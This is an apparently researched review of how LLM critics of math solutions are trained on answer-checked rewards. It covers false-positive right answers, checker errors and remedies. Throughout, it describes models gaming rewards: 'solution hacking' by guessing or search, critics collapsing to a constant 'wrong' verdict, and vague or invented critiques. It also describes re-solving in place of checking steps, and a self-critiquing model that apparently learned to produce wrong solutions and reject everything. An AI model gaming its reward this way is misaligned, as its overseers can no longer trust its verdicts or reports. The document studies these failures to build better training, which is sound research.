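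When only one of 256 attempts at a question reached the right answer, that attempt was a false positive about 30% of the time. This is bad for developers who balance right and wrong solutions within each problem, because balancing gives the most weight to these rare successes.

ProcessBench provides better measurements, broken down by difficulty, for solutions from models released in 2024 or earlier. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers in each subset, so the formula above applies directly.

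| Subset | Right-answer solutions with a flaw (f) | Reward for a perfect judge of reasoning | Share of flawed solutions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 0.98 | 97% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 0.91 | 84% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 0.84 | 76% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 0.74 | 66% |

Early reasoning models had the same problem on competition mathematics. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 146 problems that have a final answer. The models got 117 right, but graduate students with competition experience found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those, so f was about 50%. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Many olympiad problems ask for all functions or all integers with some property. A solver can often guess the answer from small cases, and the proof is the hard part.

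(Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% of the solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA training set, contain flaws. In their table, 57.7% is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning, so the flawed share is 42.3%.)

Models from 2026 still reach answers this way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and frontier problems in math, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model guesses, enumerates or searches numerically where the problem calls for a derivation. They classified 44.1% of GPT-4.1's right answers as hacked, compared with 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the lowest share of the eleven. In math, the hacking rates by difficulty were 0.5% on easy problems, 38.3% on contest problems and 41.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard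 questions written by experts. The rates by difficulty also include solutions with wrong answers, so they aren't estimates of f.

A panel of three language models made these classifications. Compared with expert labels on about 300 solutions, it missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, but that depends on how common hacking is. At those error rates, false alarms outnumber missed cases whenever the true share of hacked solutions is below about 30%, so the 8.2% and 21.0% could be too high. The false-alarm rate is clearly lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions.

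In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 for every model they tested. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check for these cases by comparing the models' solutions with reference solutions. Their explanation is that a math problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right one. When models instead had to choose the better of two responses, 20% to 30% of their correct choices came with flawed critiques.

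### Why the estimates differ

Difficulty explains much of the spread. MATH-500 is easier than the olympiad problems, and in ProcessBench the share of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning rises steeply with difficulty. But ProcessBench found flaws in 18.8% of right-answer solutions to MATH problems, so something besides difficulty must explain the gap between that result and the near-zero rate.

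How often right answers come from flawed reasoning may depend on the solver. Within each ProcessBench subset, no model had a notably higher share of flawed solutions than the others, but later studies found larger differences. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which a 4B model's right answers had all been false positives. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers were false positives, compared with 12 of o4-mini's 25. Newer versions of a model also tend to hack less. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of successive GPT models, the share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0%, but for Claude Opus it rose from 20.4% in version 4.7 to 35.2% in version 4.8.

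The definition of a flaw probably matters at least as much. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. An audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) treats any skipped intermediate step as a flaw. The human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objected only to missing steps that were essential, and were allowed to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.

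The number of flaws can depend heavily on what annotators count as a flaw. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws from solutions where the 4B model reached the right answer into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be 0. Another 15 were errors that didn't affect the result, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. A lenient annotator might pass many of these 49, which are more than a third of the total.

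Some of the hacked solutions contain no false step. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, a match proves that the answer is right. Ren and colleagues still count this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. A critic that accepts this solution has made no mistake, so the hacking rates partly measure something other than f.

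The near-zero rate on MATH-500 may also be too low, because a model judged the solutions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* describes model-based detection of flawed reasoning as having limited effectiveness, so it used human annotators to check solutions step by step.

The argument from the number of possible answers is also weaker than it looks, because it rules out blind luck but a solver may still produce a correct answer that it can't derive. Mang and colleagues had the 4B model state answers without any reasoning. Depending on the benchmark, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, even though an AIME answer can be any integer from 0 to 999. The share was 83% for solutions with a "miracle step", a sudden jump to the right result, and 63% for other false positives. They suspect that the model had memorised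 some of the answers in pretraining.

Under a strict definition, an f of 5% to 20% seems reasonable for MATH and 30% to 50% for olympiad problems. It would be lower if only serious gaps counted, and is probably lower for the best current solvers. The penalty is therefore modest for critics trained on MATH problems, as in TIPS, but large for those trained on olympiad problems.

### When the answer check is wrong

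The answer check can also reject a right answer. If the reference is 1/2 and the solution gives 0.5, a poor checker may label the solution "wrong". A critic that accepts the solution then gets a reward of 0, however well it checked the steps.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a widely used rule-based checker rejects correct answers, using a set of more than 250,000 problems. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote four solutions to each problem, and the checker rejected 226,000 of these solutions. Two language models both marked 87,000 of the rejected answers as correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with one. The main causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answers, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

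Those 87,000 make up 38.5% of the rejected answers. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this as a share of all responses. If a share e of the solutions labelled "wrong" have right answers, even a perfect judge of answers scores only 1 − e/2 on a balanced training set. With e at 38.5%, the score is 0.81, about the same as a perfect judge of reasoning gets when f is 40%.

Other studies report rates that sound much lower. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. On math, when rule-based checkers accept an answer, they are correct at least 99% of the time, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers and no wrong answer passes:

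| Solver's true accuracy | Solutions labelled "wrong", out of 100 | Of these, answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 5 (9%) |
| 80% | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| 90% | 19 | 9 (47%) |

As the solver improves, a larger share of the "wrong" labels are mistakes. The *TinyV* data fit this pattern, since 87,000 is roughly 10% of the right answers in that experiment.

Many of these errors are trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, and gave them to four checker configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. Another configuration accepts some wrong answers when the numbers are large, because it tolerates a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the right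 answer is 10,000.

Such errors may do more damage when a model can predict them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to exploit can cause the model to stop improving or collapse. Their evidence mainly concerns models that solve problems or write programs, but a critic might be affected similarly because it can see how an answer is written. If the checker often rejects answers that contain words, the critic can earn more reward by rejecting them too.

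### Remedies

Researchers have tested only some of the possible remedies on critics.

| Remedy | Tested in training critics? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer and the steps separately | Yes, but without isolating its effect | Finding a flaw earns nothing |
| Remove doubtful right-answer solutions | Partly | Needs a reliable judge of reasoning |
| Choose problems where luck is unlikely | No | Solvers can still recall or infer answers |
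| Tell the solver to give up instead of guessing | No, only on solvers | Loses some sound solutions |
| Score solutions with a rubric | No, only on solvers | Needs a rubric for each problem |
| Recheck rejected answers | No, only on solvers | The second checker may accept wrong answers |
| Use proofs scored by experts | Yes | Expensive |

The simplest way to avoid the penalty is to judge the answer and the steps separately. In TIPS, where only the verdict on the final answer earns reward, a critique can mark cancelling the 6s in 16/64 as wrong, call the answer right and earn a reward of 1. A critic that makes both judgements perfectly earns 1 whatever the value of f. Heimdall also avoids the penalty because it judges only the answer, so its approval is not a judgement of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues nevertheless cite it as an example of a verifier that their findings call into question.

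This arrangement removes the penalty for reporting a flaw but doesn't add a reward for it. It also requires the critic to judge the last step and the final answer separately. Under TIPS, the critic should mark a step wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake, so the last step of a false-positive solution may count as wrong even though it states the right answer. To give the right verdict, the critic then has to determine in some other way that the answer is right.

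The ProcessBench scores give indirect evidence that a critic can learn to find errors in solutions with right answers. The Omni-MATH subset has 759 flawed solutions, and 259 of them have right answers. A critic that never flagged a step in a right-answer solution could locate the error in at most 500 of the 759, so its F1 would be at most 79.4 even if it did everything else perfectly. The Thinking version of Qwen3-4B that Fan and colleagues trained with TIPS scored 80.0. It can't have done everything else perfectly, so it must have located errors in a fair number of right-answer solutions.

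This doesn't show that separate judgements caused the success, or that training made the critic better at these cases. To find out, researchers could train the same model with a single verdict on the whole solution and compare the two critics on the 259 false-positive solutions. Fan and colleagues' main experiments don't include this comparison.

Developers who want a verdict on the whole solution can instead remove solutions that reach the right answer but look doubtful. DeepCritic's filter for its automatic labels does something similar. A language model could also audit the reasoning, but its mistakes limit the benefit. If f is 40% and the auditor errs at the same rates as Ren and colleagues' panel, filtering lowers f only to about 24%. *Beyond Correctness* compares several ways of filtering training data, but for solvers rather than critics.

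The benefit may be small on MATH problems. Flawed solutions labelled "right" did little harm to Jia and colleagues' scorer, but the scorer doesn't write critiques, so the result may not apply to GRPO training.

Choosing better problems also lowers f. Wang and colleagues note that developers often remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from solver training or rewrite them to require a written answer. This makes sense for critic training too, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Formula answers may be safer than integers, which are easier to find by search. Ren and colleagues observed the least hacking, 16%, on a physics benchmark and the most, 42%, on the math questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but they consider the evidence that answer format played a role only suggestive. New problems would help against memorised answers. Easy problems have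 the lowest f, but a critic trained only on them gets no practice with harder mathematics.

Changing how the solver writes solutions can also make them cleaner. Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts and let them decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. On a hard math subset, the strongest version of this instruction lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of answers that were both right and free of hacking fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. By their measure, the hacked share of right answers dropped from about 19% to 6%. They derived the instruction and the judge from the same expert labels, so the instruction may have made some shortcuts harder for the judge to recognise rather than rarer.

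Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check in the solver's training with a model that scores the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. Miracle steps became 71% less common, and the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. A developer could train a critic on such a solver's solutions, or use the rubric scores as labels in place of the answer check.

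A second check is the obvious remedy when a checker rejects right answers. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, it improved solvers by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. It should also help critics, because their outcome labels come from the same kind of check. Replacing the rules entirely with a language model would be riskier. In one MATH-500 test cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language model accepted 33.6% of them. Removing stray spaces and final full stops before comparing answers takes almost no computation.

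Proof problems avoid both kinds of error because they have no final answer to guess or misread. They are the most direct remedy researchers have tried on critics, in DeepSeekMath-V2 and in Kong and colleagues' work. But experts have to read the proofs, and developers turned to answer checks largely to avoid expert review.

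## Shortcuts that earn reward without checking the steps

Even if every outcome label were correct and every right answer came from sound reasoning, a critic could earn much of the verdict-agreement reward without reading the solution closely. The simplest way is to give the same verdict every time.

### Always saying "wrong"

Suppose 80% of the training solutions are wrong. A critic that labels every solution "wrong" earns an average reward of 0.80. A critic that checks each solution, and is right 75% of the time on right and wrong solutions alike, earns only 0.75. This second critic would earn more by labeling a solution "wrong" even when it finds no error, because the chance that such a solution is right is only 0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25), or about 43%.

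GRPO also makes this habit hard to unlearn, because a group of critiques that all reach the same verdict gives no training signal. If the critic still outputs "right" 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a "right" verdict it could learn from.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a critic collapsed in this way in *Critique to Verify*. They saved the solutions that Qwen2.5-Math models wrote while learning to solve problems, then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct critique them with access to the reference solution. They first trained the critic to imitate the critiques whose verdicts matched the outcome label, then trained it with the verdict-agreement reward. When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the critic soon called almost every solution wrong. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this, and verdict accuracy then rose steadily.

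The balanced critic also helped choose answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues took 16 solutions to each problem and weighted each solution's vote by the critic's verdicts. With a 1.5B solver, the winning answer was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for an unweighted vote and 55.5% with the critic before reinforcement learning. A critic that always gives the same verdict would weight every solution equally and leave the vote unchanged.

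A critic trained on a balanced set can still judge by problem difficulty, the shortcut that Shi and Jin's filter was meant to limit. If 90% of the solutions are right for half of the problems and 10% are right for the other half, the set is balanced overall. But a critic that labels every solution to an easy problem "right" and every solution to a hard one "wrong" earns an average reward of 0.90 without reading any solutions. Training on one right and one wrong solution to each problem removes this incentive.

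### Balancing the solutions or the rewards

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, use such a filter to train one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. In what they call a first-order rollout, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and in a second-order rollout, it writes several critiques of one solution.

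The model writes five solutions to each problem. If all five are right or all are wrong, a filter discards them. Otherwise it stores one right and one wrong solution, chosen at random, and the model later critiques solutions from this store. A right solution earns a reward of 1, and a critique whose verdict matches the solution's label earns 0.7. Each GRPO update uses both solutions and critiques.

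Before reinforcement learning, the model copied 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5. It then trained on 16,000 problems. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B on five math benchmarks, in percent:

| Reinforcement learning on | Problems solved | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | – |
| Critiques only | 48.3 | 73.8 |
| Solutions only | 56.7 | – |
| Both | 59.3 | 78.6 |

Training on both gave the best results for this model and for four others from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral families. All versions used the same problems, but joint training requires the model to generate extra text, and Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it converges more slowly. The comparison therefore shows that joint training makes better use of the problems, but not necessarily of computation. The verdicts concern only the final answer, so these results don't measure how well the models check steps.

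Yang, Wang and colleagues then tested how much the filter matters, again with Qwen2.5-7B. The test set has equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a critic that always gave the same verdict would score 50.

| How they chose solutions to criticise | Problems solved | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.3 | 74.9 |
| At random, with reweighted rewards | 58.0 | 77.4 |
| With the filter | 59.3 | 78.6 |

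The reweighted reward is larger for correct verdicts on the rarer kind of solution. If E is the share of solutions that are right, a correct approval earns 0.35/E and a correct rejection earns 0.35/(1 − E). Early in training E was about 0.1, so a correct approval earned 3.50 and a correct rejection earned 0.39.

A critic that always outputs "right" earns 0.35/E on the share E of solutions labeled right, and one that always outputs "wrong" earns 0.35/(1 − E) on the rest. Both average 0.35, which is half of the 0.70 a perfect critic earns, whatever the value of E. Under the original reward, always outputting "wrong" would have earned 0.63 out of 0.70 when E was 0.1. Under the new reward, the honest critic that is right 75% of the time earns 0.525, more than either constant verdict.

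Reweighting works only if the weights still affect the advantages once they are computed. When a group contains only critiques of one solution, they all have the same weight, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Yang, Wang and colleagues write that they mix solutions and critiques in the same group, in which case the weights don't cancel. Dr. GRPO would also preserve the weights, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

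Random sampling cost this critic 3.7 points of verdict accuracy compared with the filter, which is far from a collapse. Their analysis suggests a reason. Let P₁ be the share of right solutions the critic accepts and P₂ the share of wrong solutions it rejects. Its average reward is

0.7 · [E · P₁ + (1 − E) · P₂]

If the critic rejects more often, so that P₁ falls by one percentage point and P₂ rises by one, its reward grows in proportion to 1 − 2E. As the solver improved, E rose from about 0.1 to about 0.45, so this factor fell from 0.8 to 0.1, and the incentive to reject had almost disappeared by the end of training. In *Critique to Verify*, a fixed set with 75% wrong solutions would have kept the factor at 0.5 throughout.

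A developer may also want a critic that favors rejection or approval. Yang, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0.6 for a correct approval, so rejecting has the higher expected reward once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 43%. The critic approved fewer correct solutions, but its approvals were more reliable. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

The balance can also break down when a model supplies the solutions it criticises. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained one version only to critique its own fresh solutions, and it did much worse than a version trained on a fixed set of solutions. They think the model learned to write wrong solutions and then label everything wrong, much like the loop that *$V_1$* warns of.

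"Deliberately" may be too strong, because this version never trained on the solutions themselves, so no update directly rewarded a wrong one. Training on critiques may have made the model worse at solving problems as a side effect, after which "wrong" became the safe verdict. In either case, using a fixed set of solutions prevents the problem, as does also rewarding the model for solving problems.

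### Right verdicts from bad critiques

Balancing correct and incorrect solutions in the training data removes the advantage of always giving the same verdict, but random guessing still earns an average reward of 0.5. A critique with faulty reasoning therefore often earns the reward. This can lead to superficial critiques, as in RefCritic, or invented errors, as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

*Critique to Verify* gives a rough estimate of how often critiques with correct verdicts have inaccurate content. Human reviewers read 30 such critiques from each of its two training sets and found the content accurate in 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of the other. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given the reference solution when it wrote these critiques, so a critic without the solution would probably do worse.

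To reward good critiques more than lucky ones, Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate a critique's quality by how often the model corrects the solution after reading it. If k of n revisions are right, the critique earns a bonus of 0.7 · k/n when it rejected the solution and 0.1 · k/n when it approved it, on top of the verdict reward of 0.7. They sample only one revision to save computation, so a critique gets either the full bonus or none.

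| Original solution | Critic's verdict | Reward if the revision is right | Reward if the revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "wrong" | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | "right" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right | "right" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | "wrong" | 0.7 | 0 |

They report that the bonus improved both solving and verdict accuracy on MATH-500, whether or not the model also trained on solutions. The bonus uses the same idea as RefCritic's repair term. However, a critique that wrongly rejects a correct solution still earns 0.7 if the model ignores the bad advice and keeps its answer (last row of the table), a flaw that RefCritic avoids.

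That flaw again gives the critic an incentive to always return the same verdict. Suppose revisions repair 3/8 of the wrong solutions after a rejection, preserve 80% of the right ones, and change nothing after an approval. On balanced data, always saying "wrong" then earns a reward of 0.76, while an honest critic that is right 75% of the time earns 0.73. Verdict accuracy rose during training, so the critic didn't end up rejecting everything. Giving the bonus only for correct verdicts would remove the incentive.

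Yang, Wang and colleagues also use the combined reward as a test score for critics trained without the bonus. The 7B model trained on both tasks averaged 0.88, and the one trained only on critiques averaged 0.83. About two-thirds of that difference comes from better verdicts. The rest comes from more successful revisions, which may reflect better solving rather than better critiques, because the jointly trained model also solves problems better.

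The clearest evidence that a judge's reasons can worsen while its verdicts do not comes from the preference judges that Wang and colleagues trained. They rewarded one version only for its verdicts and the other also for matching human reasons, and the two earned nearly identical verdict rewards throughout training. In the verdict-only version, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, according to DeepSeek-R1's classification. In the other version, that share fell to almost zero. The verdict-only judge also replaced specific evidence with general remarks, such as that some code "has a logical error", without saying where.

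A math critic could drift towards the same kind of remark, though probably less easily if its prompt demands a judgement on every step.

### Sensing an error without finding it

Wrong solutions often look wrong even if no one checks the steps. If a solution concludes that a school needs 7.5 buses, a critic can reject it without knowing which step failed, and the critic earns the same reward as for finding the mistake. The information bound that Fan and colleagues derived for TIPS also allows this kind of success.

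Fan and colleagues found such a case when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TIPS. The model's verdicts on final answers improved rapidly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. For its DeepSeek-R1-distilled counterpart, both improved together and then levelled off.

Their explanation is that a weaker model learns to predict whether the solution fails, while its step labels stay incomplete or poorly grounded. The distilled model already tended to check step by step, so the reward strengthened that tendency instead.

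Alternatively, the step labels may have drifted. They earn no reward, and Fan and colleagues switched off GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing kept the labels from changing. Drift and a learned shortcut would both lower F1, but comparing critiques from before and after the peak would help tell them apart. If the later critiques still described the right error but gave the wrong step number, the problem would be in the labels. The starting model matters in either case, since the distilled one kept its F1.

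Fan and colleagues propose stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the critiques start getting shorter, a rule that needs no step labels. Shorter critiques are a plausible warning sign, because a critic that has stopped checking has less to write. Fan and colleagues say the rule reduced the decline in their experiments, but they don't report by how much.

The rule could still stop training too late if F1 peaks while verdict accuracy is still improving. Critiques might also get shorter because the critic has learned to check more efficiently. A developer could track F1 directly using a few hundred solutions with human step labels, which would cost a small fraction of what it costs to label a training set.

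### Solving the problem afresh

A critic that can solve the problem can also reach a verdict by working out its own answer and rejecting the solution if the solution's final answer is different. This can earn the verdict-agreement reward, which depends only on whether the verdict is right.

Suppose the critic solves a share s of the problems. When its own answer is right, its verdict is right too. When its answer is wrong, it rejects nearly every solution, which is correct for the wrong half of a balanced set. Its average reward is therefore about

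s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

A critic that solves 80% of the problems earns a reward of about 0.90 without checking any steps. Khalifa and colleagues had observed untrained reasoning models solving problems from scratch when asked to check solutions, so a critic wouldn't need reinforcement learning to learn this shortcut.

Such a critic would wrongly reject many right solutions to hard problems, where its own answers are often wrong, but would reject wrong solutions about equally well at every level of difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found this pattern in 15 models from 2024 and 2025, prompted to judge one another's solutions. The models accepted right solutions less often as problems got harder, while their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. In some of the critiques that wrongly rejected right solutions, the critic had made its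 own mistakes in solving the problem.

But in another of their results, wrong solutions from strong solvers were much harder to catch than those from weak ones. How convincing the reasoning was would barely affect a critic that only compared answers, although such a critic might sometimes make the same mistake as a strong solver. These models therefore seem to have been influenced by the solution's reasoning, whether that helped or hurt their judgments.

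*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers a different kind of evidence that checking is more than solving the problem again. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The evidence is limited because a model that gets only 40% of its steps right can reach 60% accuracy as a judge by calling every step wrong.

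Fan and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison for critics trained on verdicts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems with the answer check as the reward, and compared it with the same model after TIPS. Scores on AIME 2026 and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) are solving accuracy in percent, averaged over four attempts per problem.

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | ProcessBench F1 |
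|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| After training as a solver | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| After TIPS | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| GooseReason-4B-Instruct | 62.5 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| After TIPS | 80.8 | 54.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 86.7 | 74.2 | 80.3 |

TIPS raised the Instruct model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points, while the model's solving stayed the same or got slightly worse. Its improvement at locating errors therefore cannot be explained only by better solving. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solves far more problems than the TIPS-trained Thinking model but scores 4.9 points lower on ProcessBench.

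The solver-trained model is a weaker control than its F1 of 62.8 suggests, because the training barely improved its solving. Its score on the 30 AIME problems rose by 2.5 points, or three extra successes in 120 attempts, and its HMMT score fell. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a large improvement in solving would affect error location. GooseReason-4B-Instruct, which solves more AIME problems than either trained version of the Instruct model, scores 72.7 on ProcessBench, so solving skill may well help.

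None of these numbers measures how the trained critic reaches its verdicts. A model can learn to re-solve problems more often when criticising, without getting better at solving them. The Thinking model solves 80% of AIME 2026 problems, so it can presumably solve most of the MATH problems in its training set and would earn nearly the full reward there by re-solving them.

Comparing answers alone can't explain an F1 of 77.7 or 85.2, since the critic also has to name the first wrong step. But the critic could write its own solution and look for the first step where the given solution differs. Teachers find errors this way too. However, the method depends on the critic's own solution being right, and it may lead the critic to reject valid steps that its own solution doesn't contain.

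One remedy would be to train on problems the critic can't solve. As s approaches 0, a critic that compares answers rejects everything and earns only 0.5 on balanced data, so it has to examine the steps to earn more. But right answers to hard problems are the most likely to come from flawed reasoning, so the outcome labels are less reliable evidence of whether the steps are correct.

### Altering a step but keeping the answer

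A more direct test is to put an error into a correct solution but leave the final answer right. A critic that only compares answers would miss the error. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) uses such a test, built from equations of the form ax + b = cx + d. One solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 correctly reaches 2x + 7 = −5, then falsely states 2x = −10, but still ends with the correct answer, x = −6.

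They asked three open models for separate judgements of the final answer, the whole solution and the first wrong step. They also varied the style of the solutions. Some took the usual route, while others included valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides for no reason. This is how often two of the models rejected the whole solution, in percent:

| Solution | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
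| Usual steps, no error | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Usual steps, an error and a wrong answer | 98.1 | 82.5 |
| Usual steps, an error but the right answer | 98.3 | 83.1 |
| Unusual steps, no error | 75.6 | 83.9 |
| Unusual steps, an error and a wrong answer | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| Unusual steps, an error but the right answer | 72.0 | 73.9 |

With the usual steps, both models caught the error equally often whether the final answer was right or wrong. They evidently didn't rely on comparing answers, at least in simple algebra. The test makes detection somewhat easy, though, because restoring the right answer creates a second visible fault: x = −6 doesn't follow from 2x = −10.

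The lower half of the table shows a different shortcut: both models seem to have treated an unfamiliar step as a mistake. They rejected valid solutions with unusual steps at least as often as flawed ones, so a rejection of such a solution was not evidence of an error. When an unusual solution contained an error but had the right answer, GPT-OSS 20B located the error in 24% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 9%, compared with 98% and 82% when the steps were the usual ones.

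After supervised training on 4,000 labelled examples with explanations refined by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 95% of the valid unusual solutions, up from 24%. But it rejected only 57% of the unusual solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, down from 72%. That is still a large net improvement, since before training it rejected both kinds at about the same rate.

The verdict-agreement reward should discourage this shortcut if the training data contains enough unusual solutions. An unusual solution with a right answer is labeled "right", so a critic that rejects it for its style loses reward. If the solver always takes the usual route, the reward never penalizes the shortcut.

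*C2-Faith* (2026) also altered steps in chains of reasoning and examined what OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about them. When the model caught an alteration, it tended to say that the step "does not follow" or contradicts something earlier. When it missed one, it tended to say that the step "directly follows", apparently because the step sounded plausible. It missed more alterations in steps with procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", and caught more in steps with fractions, roots or other concrete expressions it could verify. A critic that checks only what is easy to compute will miss many errors of logic.

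These tests used prompted models or supervised training, so they don't show what critics learn from the verdict-agreement reward. *PRIME* (2026) has a set of solutions with right answers and flawed derivations that researchers could use to compare critics before and after training with that reward. They could also delete the steps and give the critic only the problem and the final answer. If its verdicts were nearly as accurate as before, it would not have needed the steps to earn its reward.

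## From school problems to competition problems

Answer-checked labels are most reliable on grade-school problems, where few right answers come from flawed reasoning. These problems are also plentiful, and most have short numerical answers. But developers mainly want critics for olympiad problems and harder mathematics, where labels are noisier and many problems ask for a proof, which can't be graded by checking a final answer. Developers could avoid much of this trouble if a critic trained on easy problems could also check hard ones.

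### Why checking might or might not transfer

A line of algebra needs the same check in a school exercise and in an olympiad solution. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GenRM, a critic trained only on grade-school problems. A solution to a competition problem simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2. GenRM expanded the expression, got 3x/2 − 13 and rejected the step. A scorer trained on the same problems, but without written reasoning, gave the solution 0.83. GenRM's score averaged 0.44 over 32 critiques, which is far from a confident rejection.

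One reason for doubt is that competition solutions are longer. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the average length of solutions in two benchmarks. In ProcessBench, it is 264 tokens for GSM8K problems, 510 for MATH and about 757 for the two olympiad-level parts. In *Hard2Verify*, which uses recent olympiad problems, it is 2,008. Suppose a critic raises no false objections to a correct GSM8K solution 95% of the time. At the same rate of false objections per token, it would raise none to a correct *Hard2Verify* solution only about 68% of the time.

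Errors also become subtler. One model-written olympiad solution in *Hard2Verify* includes the false claim that every root of r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0 other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the equation factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, so −2 is also a root. Checking this takes only basic algebra, but a critic first has to doubt a plausible general claim and think of testing a small case, and grade-school solutions offer little practice at either.

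A critic trained on easy problems may also learn to compare its own answer with the solution's instead of checking the steps. This shortcut fails on proofs and on problems the critic can't solve.

### Early evidence, from 2024

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, divided MATH by difficulty, from level 1 to level 5. They trained Llemma models, open math models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, to score solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3. They then used the scores to weight a majority vote on problems from all levels. The weighted vote beat an unweighted one, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5.

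They also used a scorer trained on easy problems to reward a 7B solver on hard ones. These are the shares of problems solved, in percent:

| Training of the solver | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with the answer check | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the scorer's rewards added | 53.8 | 16.0 |

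The last version solved 34.0% of problems overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier solver trained on all levels. Almost all of its improvement came on easy problems. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 15.3% to 16.0%, which is two more solved out of about 260 in the test. With Direct Preference Optimization, another training method, adding hard problems to the training lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. The scorer was therefore useful for choosing among finished solutions to hard problems, but much less useful as a reward.

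Most of these scorers were trained on step labels. Sun and colleagues' programming experiment is closer to answer-checked training, because the scorer was trained only on whether whole programs were correct. A 34B scorer trained on introductory problems raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7% by choosing the best of 16 programs. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose only from one to three.

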